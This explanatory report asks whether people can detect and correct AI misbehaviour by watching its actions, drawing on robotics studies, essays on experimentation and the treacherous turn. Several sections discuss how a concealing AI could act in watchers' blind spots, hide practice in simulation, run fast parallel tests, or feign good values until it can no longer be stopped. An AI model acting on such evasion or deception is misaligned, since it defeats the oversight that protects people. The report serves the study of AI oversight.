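# Can people detect and correct AI misbehaviour by watching what it does in the real world?

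## What does correcting an AI by watching its actions require?

Action monitoring means judging an AI system by its actions and their effects, without access to its reasoning. Factory operators have supervised automatic machinery in roughly this way for decades, watching it run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Now that AI systems move objects and change live computer systems, some people expect to be able to catch an AI whose behaviour becomes harmful in the same way.

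Human correction worked well when Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard, as reported in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator watched the arm's repeated attempts and could steer it with a 3D mouse. When the arm got stuck or headed for a position it could not recover from, the operator steered it back and then returned control. After an hour and a half of training, the arm seated the card in all 100 test trials. On the tasks for which the team plotted learning curves, the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training.

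Robotics laboratories still keep a person in this position two years later. In *PAKT* (2026), a person can hold down a button to pause the learned behaviour and then guide the arm by hand. The system in *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses software for part of the correction but keeps a human override as an external safety layer.

This report examines a claim that generalises from cases like these: people can catch and correct an AI's misbehaviour because its actions are visible. Misbehaviour here means AI conduct that the system's operators did not want and would stop if they understood it. The memory-card case was easy partly because the arm's actions were visible, but also because the task had a clear success condition, someone had the job of watching, and the arm's low-level controller was gentle enough that even random movements were safe to try.

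### Agents, actions and physical trial and error

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) restates Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) emphasizes that an agent works in a loop, observing what its last step did and revising the next one, whereas a single call to a model ends with the answer.

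An action changes the environment as soon as the agent takes it, whereas an output, such as a forecast or a recommended drug dose, has no effect until somebody uses it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes standard definitions in which an AI system "generates outputs" and an AI agent "takes actions to achieve its goals". The distinction is less clear when software executes a model's text automatically, since a command to delete a file becomes an action when a program runs it.

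Actions also come in sequences, and a sequence, unlike a single output, could in principle give people time to intervene partway through, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies incidents involving AI agents. In the incidents it lists under a lack of timely intervention, that time ran out before anyone could step in.

Trial and error means taking actions, seeing the results and adjusting, so some of the actions will be mistakes. In a simulation, mistakes are easy to undo because the program can return to a saved state. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the physical world differs because it has no exact, easy reset, so a spilled chemical or a contaminated sample may take a great deal of work to restore, or may be impossible to recover. Physical practice is also slow. The trained arm took 4.8 seconds to seat a memory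 card, which allows about a thousand attempts in an hour and a half, and fewer if somebody has to put the card back each time. Every attempt also requires a robot, parts and an operator's attention, and it happens in a room where people can see it. Optimists base their case on this visibility, but people disagree about whether a dangerous AI would need physical experiments at all.

### Five steps that must all succeed

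For watching to work as a safeguard, five things have to happen in order:

1. The harmful action leaves a visible trace.
2. Somebody sees the trace.
3. That person recognises it as harmful.
4. They can stop the action in time.
5. The correction lasts, so that the same misbehaviour does not come back.

Suppose the arm is about to bend a contact pin on the motherboard. The operator may fail to prevent it because the card hides the pin from every camera, because they are looking at something else, because they mistake the card's tilt for ordinary wobble, or because they recognise the problem but reach the mouse too late. Even if they save the pin, the arm may make the same move the next day.

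*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown for human oversight. Monitoring requires that relevant cues are available, that people detect them, and that people interpret them correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer is able to act and that a workable intervention exists. Being able to act covers permission, skill and willingness, so a worker who sees the problem in time but has no authority to halt the line fails the fourth condition. The researchers developed the framework in a multidisciplinary seminar and tried it on four domains, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. The framework is good evidence of what can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

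*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a shorter chain (detect, understand, decide, intervene) but notes that an automatic limit can act on a warning sign before any human understands the problem. For example, a limit on how hard a robot arm may push protects the motherboard even when nobody is watching.

Since every step must succeed, the chances multiply. Write p₁ for the chance that the action leaves a trace, p₂ for the chance that somebody sees a trace that is there, and so on, each on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. The chance that the whole safeguard works is then

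P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

If each step had an illustrative 0.9 probability of success, P would be about 0.59. The safeguard would then miss about two in five harmful actions, even though each step is fairly reliable.

Trial and error, however, makes detection more likely, because it produces many mistakes and so many chances to notice one. If the probabilities of trace, sight and recognition are each still 0.9, a watcher has a probability of about 0.73 of spotting any single mistake and about 0.98 of spotting at least one of three. This is a reason for optimism, but the second figure assumes that the misses are independent. A camera that does not cover the bin would miss all three mistakes. *Physical AI* gives a similar warning about its own formula for robot tasks with many stages, where one shared calibration error can spoil stage after stage.

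### The timing condition

Stopping an action in time is a race against the intervention window: the time between the first visible sign of a harmful action and the moment after which nobody can prevent the harm. An intervention is any human act that blocks, stops, overrides or reverses what the AI is doing. It prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < intervention window,

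or, in symbols, t_notice + t_decide + t_act < W. The time to act includes the machine's share, such as the delay on the line and the braking of the motors. If the first visible sign is the damage itself, W is zero and no operator is quick enough. *Physical AI* makes the point with a laboratory robot: an alarm after a fragile vial breaks has a different value from one that comes while the robot can still correct its grip.

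Suppose a robot arm carrying a steel tool swings off course and hits a glass vessel half a second after the deviation becomes visible. If the operator needs 0.4 seconds to notice, 0.3 to decide, and another 0.3 to press the button and bring the arm to rest, stopping it takes 1.0 second, and the vessel breaks even though the operator was paying attention. At a quarter of the speed, the impact would come 2.0 seconds after the first visible deviation, and the same operator would stop the arm with a second to spare.

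Luo's team had a robot flick one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They judged live correction impractical for this task, so they gave the system 30 recorded expert demonstrations instead.

Correction can also fail when harm builds slowly. In another example with illustrative numbers, an AI controls a pump that doses a chemical into a water tank, and it starts to overdose slightly. The concentration becomes harmful after 72 hours. If an operator reads the gauge once a day, noticing the problem takes up to 24 hours. Checking the reading takes 4 more, and shutting off the pump and flushing the tank takes 2, for a total of at most 30 hours, which is well within the limit. If the operator reads the gauge only once a week, noticing can take up to 168 hours, so the concentration may become harmful before anyone sees the problem.

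The checklist in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) measures human attention in hours of monitoring per day or, for a system that nobody monitors regularly, by the time between check-ups. It needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the delay before the AI has a significant effect, such as minutes, hours or days. Most such estimates can't be much more precise, given how much people vary in noticing that a machine is going wrong.

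Software agents often resemble the swinging arm. In some of the incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, agents finished consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react, and in others they never paused for human approval. The paper's taxonomy also includes stop commands that fail to reach the agent or to change its behaviour, which makes t_act infinite in the symbols above. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the concern that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents.

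### When nobody can undo the harm

Missing the window to intervene matters less if somebody can repair the damage afterwards. Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo at acceptable cost. The definition includes cost because people could undo a lot of harm with enough money and labour, but in practice won't. *Revisable by Design* (2026) likewise counts an agent's action as irreversible when compensating for it would be prohibitively expensive.

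*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for fully undoing a software agent's action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or whoever it acts for must have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 software tools that agents can call. They put 333 in the safest class, which covers calls that only read data, and 115 of the other 203 in the class that is hardest to recover from.

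Those labels are drafts that the two authors made with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, and agreed with the draft in 75 of 148 ratings. In 67 of the other 73, Sufi rated the action harder to undo than the draft did. The exact share is therefore unreliable, but the review gives no reason to think the drafts overstate how hard the actions are to undo.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, since reverting a file on one computer does not retract a software release already sent to users. Physical actions tend to fail the first of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements because there is no saved copy to restore, for example after a robot mixes the wrong reagents. A person has to catch such mistakes before the action is taken, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends more evidence and more independent review the harder an action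 is to repair.

### Error, wrong objective and concealment

Misbehaviour can come from an honest error, a wrong objective or deliberate concealment. Watching an AI's actions helps more with some of these than with others.

Watching works best on honest errors, where the AI is pursuing what its operators want but gets it wrong. Nothing in the process favours mistakes that are hard to see. If a robot drops a memory card, for example, anyone can find it on the bench. Watching still misses silent failures, which produce no alarm or visible sign at the time. *Physical AI* describes a robot whose joints move normally during a liquid transfer while the reading on the balance stays the same, which may mean that it transferred nothing. Somebody watching only the arm would miss the problem, though they would notice it at once if they watched the balance.

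An AI with the wrong objective competently does something its operators did not want, so correcting it depends mostly on recognising that the result is wrong. The memory-card arm got its reward from an image classifier, a program that used camera pictures to determine whether the card was in the slot. Such classifiers generally scored above 95% on the team's evaluation data, and the team gathered extra examples where needed to address errors. Luo and colleagues report no such problem with the finished arm. But if an arm did find an angle at which the classifier mistook a loose card for a seated one, it would practise that move until it looked expert. A watcher could still catch the error, since the arm would not be hiding the loose card, but only by knowing what a seated card looks like and checking the card rather than the arm's movement.

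Deliberate concealment changes what good behaviour is worth as evidence. An AI that chooses its actions partly for what observers will conclude from them behaves well when it expects to be watched, and so does a trustworthy one. What should move the watcher's opinion is the ratio

P(good conduct | trustworthy) ÷ P(good conduct | concealing),

and when that ratio is close to 1, a long clean record says very little. A harmful act that somebody does see remains strong evidence. But the AI is now working against the first two steps, by acting where nobody looks or by choosing actions that leave no trace, and the independence behind the "at least one of three" calculation is gone. Honest errors fall where they fall, while a concealing AI would put its harmful actions in the watcher's blind spots.

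### Stopping this harm and preventing the next one

An operator who sees a robot arm sweeping a tray towards the edge of a bench can press stop without knowing which of these causes is responsible. Preventing the arm from doing it again is harder, because the remedy depends on the cause.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which looks across many cases and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. *Physical AI* draws the same distinction for robots and adds that a change to future behaviour needs its own physical trials. It gives the example of a robot that goes wrong because its camera mount has worked loose. The right response is to tighten the mount and recalibrate, because retraining after every deviation risks teaching the model to compensate for failing hardware.

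In the memory-card experiment, each takeover both protected the hardware and added to the training data. To test how much the live corrections mattered, the team trained without them and supplied 200 recorded demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. Success dropped from 100% to 48% on the memory-card task and from 100% to zero on fitting a car dashboard panel. It stayed at 100% on flipping an object in a pan, so that task did not need the live corrections.

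The falling rate of intervention is weak evidence by itself, because an operator who has stopped noticing mistakes also intervenes less. The test trials make the case much stronger, as does the fact that the computer booted after the robot had run the whole assembly. Both checked the robot's results, which was easy because everyone knew what a finished motherboard should do. If an AI has the wrong objective and no such check exists, the same procedure may remove only the behaviour that the operator happened to see.

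## Would a dangerous AI have to experiment where people can see it?

People can catch a harmful AI by watching it only if it does something visible before it is ready to do serious damage. An AI that could perfect a dangerous technology by thought alone might give no warning until it used the result. One that had to build prototypes, watch them fail and try again would leave evidence, perhaps for years. Much of the debate over which is more realistic has taken place in essays and their comment threads.

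### The case for a long warning

Nikita Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, argued that people would have decades to detect and correct AI misbehaviour. He was replying to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had sketched how a very intelligent AI might design a decisive weapon on a computer and get unwitting people to make it. Sokolsky thought the sketch assumed, without saying so, that the design would work without the long run of failures that human inventors go through.

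Sokolsky begins with a list of famously fast projects. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna went from the sequence of the Covid virus to a first batch of vaccine in 45 days. But both teams were building on decades of earlier work. Sokolsky gives much longer times for technologies with little to build on.

| Technology | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Wright brothers' first work to mass manufacture | 27 |
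| Submarine | Proof of concept in 1800 to sinking a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's relativity paper to 1945 | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis in 1984 to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED lighting | Experimental device to commercial lighting | at least 30 |
| Digital photography | Development until it overtook film | about 30 |

Sokolsky grants that an AI would think faster than these inventors and never sleep, but argues that it would still need people to do its physical work. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways and ships, and an AI that got rid of people before replacing their labour would soon lose whatever keeps its computers running. A commenter he quotes adds that hacking a factory isn't enough to repurpose it. Highly automated plants make a fixed set of products, need physical refitting to make anything else, and rely on people to load materials and finish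 the goods. New chips take roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make even when the machinery exists. Sokolsky estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

An AI that didn't care about its own survival could ignore the supply chain. Sokolsky thinks this would gain it little, because the destructive plans he considers are either already within human reach or need new technology, which would again require trial and error. One commenter objected that a plan humans could already carry out can be far more dangerous when an AI pursues it much faster and more persistently.

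The 30-year figure is the weakest part of the case, because the periods in the table depend on which events are chosen as the start and end. Starting from the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, the atomic bomb took less than seven years. The Wright brothers had a successful prototype after four years, and the other 23 years in the table were spent waiting for mass manufacture. A commenter pointed out that submarines went through long periods when there was little pressure to develop them. Sokolsky's dates therefore measure how long societies took, including the years when hardly anyone was trying. Another commenter expected people to survive no more than a year after the release of an AI that could plan and reason over the long term as well as most accountants.

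It is much harder to dispute that physical work takes time and that people currently do most of it. But in Sokolsky's own forecast, everyone can see the AI's experiments and people approve of them, so they do not catch it. The AI spends decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, and turns on them when it no longer needs them.

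### What experience is for

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, disputed the assumption that a new skill has to come from practice. In his toy model, a rule of thumb is a record that a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Anyone who fully knew the environment and the goal could derive the rule from them, so practice would add no information. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see, without playing a game, that the centre is a good first square.

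Ruthenis accepts that practice is often the most efficient way to learn how a real environment works, since its rules aren't given in advance, but he denies that it is the only way. In the comments, he says that engineers could in principle get a rocket right on the first launch if they learned enough from smaller experiments, including some that don't involve a rocket. They don't work this way because it would usually cost far too much.

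The AI would still be experimenting, but an observer watching for failed rocket launches would not see any. Ruthenis's critics were more interested in whether this was possible at all. One complained that he gave no example of people making a major engineering breakthrough in a field that deals with physical reality without hands-on experience. The same commenter accepted that pure thought is enough for toy problems and for problems whose type of solution people already know, but said it is not enough where the outcome depends on physical details too messy to simulate. Ruthenis conceded that he should have said more about environments whose structure is hidden.

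Both writers discuss AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ruthenis, replying to a commenter, takes it as proof that existing data can contain answers that people have failed to extract. Sokolsky's 2022 essay stressed its limits. It gave one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape, and it did not handle complexes of several proteins. Later versions do predict many such complexes, so that part of his objection is partly out of date. Neither writer dwells on the source of AlphaFold's data, which was protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Those experiments were done long beforehand and for other reasons, and nobody watching the program could have learned anything from them about what it would later be able to do.

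### The pinball table

A commenter on Ruthenis's essay answered him with the example of pinball, based on a calculation in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023). Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, any uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 240 million, so an error the size of an atom has grown to a couple of centimetres, about the width of a disk. Knowing the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces.

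The commenter adds that a real table has worn bumpers and slight irregularities that no photograph shows. To learn about them, a player has to send the ball across the whole surface at various speeds and angles and watch what it does. On this view, a very intelligent player would need fewer experiments than the thousands of games a person needs, but it would still need some.

Ruthenis replied that sensors could examine the table instead, which would make playing unnecessary. But somebody would have to install the sensors, which is also a physical act, although observers would see a camera above a table instead of a long run of bad games. Ruthenis also thought pinball a poor comparison for new technology. Only someone who has examined a particular table knows its flaws, whereas the laws of physics affect everything and so leave evidence everywhere, including in data that people have already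 collected.

The pinball argument also has a problem, which *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* points out. Applied to people, the same reasoning implies that they can't carry out plans in a chaotic world, which they plainly do. Pinball players wait for the ball to come back and hit it again, instead of predicting 12 bounces ahead. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, makes the related point that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that people are anywhere near them. But an AI that corrects its course as pinball players do has to act, look at the result and act again, which gives observers something to watch.

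### Can simulation replace the test?

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reviews Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and uses one of the book's arguments against it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that some processes, such as evolution, are so complex that nobody can predict the details, however clever they are. The reviewer agrees, but asks why a superhuman AI could then design living things at will. The reviewer argues that past a certain point the AI would have to check its predictions with real experiments, which are slow and prone to error.

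Computational physics illustrates the difficulty. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a solid, but they can't solve it exactly for most useful materials, so they use approximations. With one common approximation, computing time grows as the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation with 100 electrons takes one minute, one with 1,000 takes about 17 hours. With a more accurate method, computing time grows as the fourth power, and the same increase turns one minute into about a week. Even a perfect calculation for pure silicon would not reveal which impurities are in a particular block of it.

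In the comments under an earlier Understanding AI article, two people disagreed about whether simulation can replace real-world testing. One of them, apparently the article's author, argued that every rocket simulation rests on simplifying assumptions, and that only a launch can show whether they were the right ones. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification, so that the real rocket differs from the simulated one. The other replied that engineers get a new skyscraper right the first time, without letting prototypes fall down, by simulating it and drawing on what they know from earlier ones.

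Both examples are sound, but they differ in how much people already know. Structural engineers stay within conditions that others have measured thoroughly. An AI could do the same by choosing designs whose behaviour it can predict, so its need for tests depends heavily on how far its plan departs from existing technology. The reader who raised the skyscrapers also made probably the most important point in the exchange, which is that a dangerous AI could still run some tests, as long as they were few enough and fast enough that people couldn't respond.

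### Fewer tests and faster ones

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the sceptics' case. On their book's companion site, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which go on riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. In general, if thinking takes up a share f of a project and an AI thinks s times as fast, the project takes

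(1 − f) + f/s

of the original time. Suppose a 30-year project was two-thirds thinking and one-third waiting for tests. Even infinitely fast thought would leave ten years of waiting.

That assumes the tests stay the same, and their reply is that an intelligent experimenter would change them. It could find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many tests at once, or combine several questions in one complicated test. It could also skip a test by building a device that works whatever the answer is. They mention the Human Genome Project, where people kept working to remove bottlenecks and finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years. This is fair evidence that clever people can speed up experimental work, though the project still took about 13 years.

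These shortcuts differ in how much they leave for an observer to notice. Finding the answer in old data removes a test altogether, and combining questions means fewer tests. Running tests in parallel leaves just as many to notice but gives people less time to intervene. If each test takes a week, 200 tests take almost four years one after another, but only a week in parallel. Replacing one reliable test with many quick, rough ones gives people more to notice. An AI in a hurry would therefore choose different experiments from an AI avoiding attention. Similarly, a commenter on Sokolsky's essay expected an AI with human cooperation to do research much faster than humans, but thought that a need for secrecy might slow it down a lot.

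### Counting the chances to notice

How much the number of tests matters is easy to calculate. Let q be the probability that somebody notices a given trial, where noticing includes recognising it as dangerous. If the trials are independent, the probability that all n of them pass unnoticed is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q = 2%, which describes rather poor observers. The chance that they miss every trial is about 82% for ten trials and about 2% for 200. At 35 trials, it becomes slightly more likely than not that somebody has noticed. So even inattentive people would probably catch a long programme of experiments, though quite attentive ones may miss a short one. If better modelling cuts 200 trials to 20, the chance of escaping notice rises from 2% to 67%. Even if the sceptics are right that experiments never fall to zero, better modelling can still remove most of the protection they were counting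 on.

People also have to notice early enough. At q = 2%, the first detection takes 50 trials on average, which is too late if the AI needs only 40.

Like the earlier calculation for three mistakes, this one fails when the trials share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all the experiments take place where observers have a 4% chance of noticing each one, and a 50% chance that they all take place where nobody sees anything. The average q is still 2%, but the results are very different.

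| Number of trials | All unnoticed, independent trials | All unnoticed, possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 83% |
| 35 | 49% | 62% |
| 200 | 2% | 50% |

The blind spot makes almost no difference over a handful of trials, but over 200 it removes nearly all the reassurance, because in half of the cases extra trials don't give anyone another chance to catch the AI. The probability that it escapes detection therefore never drops below 50%, however long the experiments go on. Deliberate concealment would make detection even less likely.

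Dependence between trials can also help the observers. A neighbour who ignores one strange noise may call someone after the fifth, so q rises as suspicion builds. This happens only if the same people keep seeing the signs or the people who see them talk to each other.

### Practice in simulation

Robots already do much of their trial and error in simulation, where bystanders can't see it. A program controls thousands of copies of a virtual robot at once and adjusts after each batch of attempts. The copies can stumble and fall without breaking anything. Engineers vary the friction, the weight of the parts and the ground from copy to copy, and shove the virtual robots at random, so that the real world will look like one more variation. They then load the finished controller onto a physical robot.

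In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking controllers for humanoid robots in 15 minutes on a single gaming graphics card, then ran them on real robots. A person in the laboratory could watch the robot walk, but the thousands of falls the controller learned from happened only in simulation, and anyone who wanted to know about those falls would have had to examine the training records. Sokolsky objected in 2022 that the most impressive robots followed pre-programmed runs on courses people had designed for them, but this objection has since lost much of its force.

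Walking suits this method because physicists understand rigid bodies and gravity well enough to build a good simulator. Contact between small parts is harder to model, and Luo's team trained its memory-card arm on the real motherboard. Inventions that depend on unknown physics or chemistry are even harder to simulate, since nobody can write a simulator for behaviour that hasn't been measured. An AI could therefore use simulation to hide practice at known kinds of task much better than it could hide discovery. This is somewhat reassuring if the danger comes from a new technology, but not very reassuring if it comes from a robot using ordinary skills for a bad purpose.

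### Laboratories run by AI

Research is also moving into places where fewer people can see it. In an automated laboratory, robots measure out liquids, move samples and record the results, and a model can use those results to choose the next round of experiments. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments to make a standard method of producing proteins cheaper, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. Over six rounds, the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of production fell by about 40%. People still handled the supplies and improved the procedures.

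A technician in that room sees trays going in and out of machines, and the trays look much the same whatever the experiment is for. Someone who can't understand one trial by watching it will therefore almost always fail to understand the others. If each of the 36,000 trials instead gave observers a separate 2% chance of understanding it, they would almost certainly find out what the experiment was for. Reading the designs would tell an observer more, but each round contained about 6,000 of them, and spending one minute on each would take 100 hours per round.

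The same automation leaves unusually good evidence, because a machine can log every mixture and result, whereas a human chemist working late may write down very little. Other software could search those logs as the work goes on. This is still a way of monitoring actions, but it relies on somebody deciding in advance what to record and what to search for. The human hands Sokolsky mentions are also still needed to load the supplies. The people doing this could stop the work, but they may have no idea what the experiment is about and so see no reason to.

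### What people noticed before the Tokyo subway attack

The case for a long warning depends on people recognising dangerous experiments when they see them. We can test this against a human example, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. On 20 March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. The group had been experimenting for years, and several of its earlier attacks had failed.

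In the summer of 1993, people living near the group's building in the Kameido district of Tokyo complained of a foul smell. The group refused to let local officials in, so the officials examined the outside of the building and took samples. The smell came from an attempted biological attack, as Takahashi, Keim and colleagues described in *Emerging Infectious Diseases* in 2004. Nobody realised this at the time, and scientists did not identify what was in a stored sample until tests that began in 1999.

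In June 1994 the group released nerve gas in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. This time the harm was obvious, but the police concentrated on a local man who had called for help and who kept chemicals at home. The authorities apologised to him the following year. In July 1994, villagers near the group's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji reported noxious fumes. The police took soil samples there, and by November they had evidence linking the compound to the gas used in Matsumoto. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* published the finding on 1 January 1995. The police were wary of acting against a legally recognised religious organisation, and they were still preparing their raids when the group attacked the subway.

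Suppliers saw even less, because the orders looked like ordinary business. Investigators for a United States Senate subcommittee described in 1995 how the group bought through companies it had set up itself.

Part of this history supports Sokolsky. A wealthy group with trained scientists failed repeatedly, its failures were noticeable, and about 20 months passed between the complaints in Kameido and the subway attack. But the neighbours reported a smell, and the officials who received the complaint had no reason to suspect a weapon. The police found strong evidence about four months before the attack, but had not acted by the time it happened.

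One case isn't enough to estimate q. This one is famous because the attack went ahead, and researchers would have studied the group far less if the police had broken it up after the first complaint. The Japanese authorities had also never dealt with anything like it, so they had no earlier example to compare the smell with. People watching for a new kind of dangerous experiment by an AI would probably have no earlier examples either.

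## Would a badly aligned AI give itself away early?

A dangerous experiment could alert people to a badly aligned AI, meaning an AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, and so could the AI's everyday conduct. If it lied to a user or ignored an order to stop while it was still too weak to do much damage, people could retrain it or scrap it. But an AI that understood this would have a reason to behave well until it was strong. How much an observer can learn from years of good behaviour depends on whether a badly aligned AI is more likely to misbehave early or to wait.

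### Why a bad AI might behave well

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the second possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and named it the treacherous turn. It rests on two claims that Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal, including one that nobody meant to give it. The other is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, help with almost any final goal. The scenario then goes as follows:

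1. Training leaves an AI with a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. The AI comes to understand that people are watching it and can switch it off or retrain it.
3. While people have this power, openly pursuing the goal would get the AI switched off, so it cooperates.
4. As it becomes more intelligent, it cooperates better. People see that smarter versions behave better, and they trust it with more.
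5. Once people can no longer stop it, cooperation no longer serves its goal, and it acts against them without warning.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem of spotting a badly aligned AI early to *King Lear*, in which Lear divides his kingdom by asking his three daughters how much they love him. The two elder daughters make elaborate speeches, but the test is useless because a daughter who only wants land has at least as much reason to make a speech as one who loves him.

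Whether an AI at step 3 waits depends on its chances of success now and later. Suppose it has a 5% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 60% chance if it is still running in five years. If it expects to last that long, waiting is much better. But if people regularly replace old models, it may have only a 5% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it a 3% chance of success. It would do better to act at once, and it would probably fail where people could see it. So even a calculating AI might give itself away early if it expected to be replaced soon.

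### Why faking good values might be hard

Ben Goertzel, who works on building human-level AI, has long criticised this argument. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), he accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn, but saw no reason to think it especially likely. He argued that the AIs people build will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will design them, work with them and teach them.

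Goertzel gave a more specific reason in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He considers a system that grows from below human intelligence to roughly human level and has little computing power beyond what its work requires. People teach it human values reasonably consistently, through real dealings with it. Goertzel thinks such a system will very probably come to hold those values. Human values are a complicated network of beliefs and judgements, and he expects that having them would be much easier for a system with limited resources than pretending to. He compares this to the way lies quickly become complicated, and to the way people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely.

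The essay grew out of an argument by Richard Loosemore, who was answering the worry that an AI told to maximise human happiness might put everyone on a drip of pleasure-inducing chemicals. Loosemore thought that an AI that could ignore what people meant so completely would have gone wrong long before, on simple requests. It might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one. This is a good argument against an AI that is confused or disregards instructions in general, but it doesn't work against one that moves the block correctly because doing so keeps it running.

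Goertzel's thesis is about systems that people teach well. Predicting an early warning requires a further inference, that if faking good values is hard, an AI with bad values will do it poorly at first and people will notice. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, calls it a "sordid stumble" when a misaligned AI shows its bad values before it can hide them.

The argument does not cover a system with plenty of spare computing power, or one whose teachers reward the wrong things. Goertzel also allows that it may hold better for some designs than for others. According to the LessWrong page, many tasks reward an AI for being more capable, but relatively few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a human. An AI's ability to fake good values could therefore grow faster than the values themselves.

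The comparison with lying also seems weaker than it looks. A liar has to keep many false statements consistent, but a badly aligned AI that does its job well has far fewer to keep track of. While it is weak, its best plan calls for nearly the same actions as an honest AI's.

### How long the clumsy stage lasts

Michaël Trazzi, who writes on AI safety, put both scenarios on a single timeline and compared it to a child's development. The AI first learns that a supervisor is watching, then realises that it would rather not be watched, and only later becomes able to deceive. Trazzi thinks Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about how long the stages before deception last and how obvious the AI's bad aims are during them. When a commenter asked whether Bostrom had described the disagreement this way, Trazzi presented it as his own opinion.

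Both quantities make a large difference. Suppose an AI slips once a month during the clumsy stage, and people have an independent 30% chance of recognising each slip as misbehaviour. They have an 88% chance of catching at least one slip if the stage lasts six months, but only 30% if it lasts one month. If the stage begins and ends between two inspections of the same training run, they may have no chance.

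Another commenter pointed out that the stages need not come in order, and that the AI might pass through them without acting, just by learning to predict which situations its supervisor judges badly. A small program meant to demonstrate the treacherous turn raised the same issue, and people discussing it agreed that it showed Goertzel's pattern instead. One of them noted that if an AI's knowledge of its supervisor did not come from experience, it would have to come from somewhere else, such as reading, which the program could not do. But today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including text about how people test and supervise AI, so they need not learn about supervision by getting caught. This seems to be the biggest change since Goertzel wrote, and it makes it more plausible that the clumsy stage would be short.

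If people do catch an AI in the clumsy stage, they still have to respond well. Trazzi thought that parents use the same stage in childhood to correct a child's values. A commenter replied that this correction improves the child's tactics rather than their morals, because the child learns that cooperation based on lies doesn't last as long as cooperation based on truth. Trazzi's own proposal was to destroy an AI that clumsily deceives its supervisors and start again.

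### An AI with nothing to hide

A commenter on the timeline described a third possibility, in which the AI's good behaviour is sincere. For example, an AI might have the goal of maximising smiles. While it knows of no better source of smiles than happy people, it works hard to make people happy, and to anyone watching it would seem kinder than most humans. Much later, when it is far more capable, it finds that it could replace people with something that meets its goal more efficiently.

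Trazzi objected that the AI would know all along that replacing people was worth more to it and would only be waiting for better odds, so in a sense it would still be pretending. The commenter answered that no real AI can consider every long-term plan, and that an AI might dismiss this one as a waste of effort until it became feasible. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that Bostrom's definition covers such a case, since it does not require the early good behaviour to be part of a strategy.

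Goertzel's argument relies on faking being hard, so it doesn't apply to an AI that isn't faking anything. Even a complete record of such an AI's reasoning would contain no plan to deceive. An observer might notice small oddities, such as a tendency to flatter people when they needed help, but these would look like ordinary faults, and people would probably fix them one at a time.

### Faults that nobody sees

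In most engineering, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that if this method works for AI, humanity will probably be fine, so the danger lies mainly in cases where it fails. The treacherous turn is one such case, but he thinks there are more robust ones that don't require the AI to scheme.

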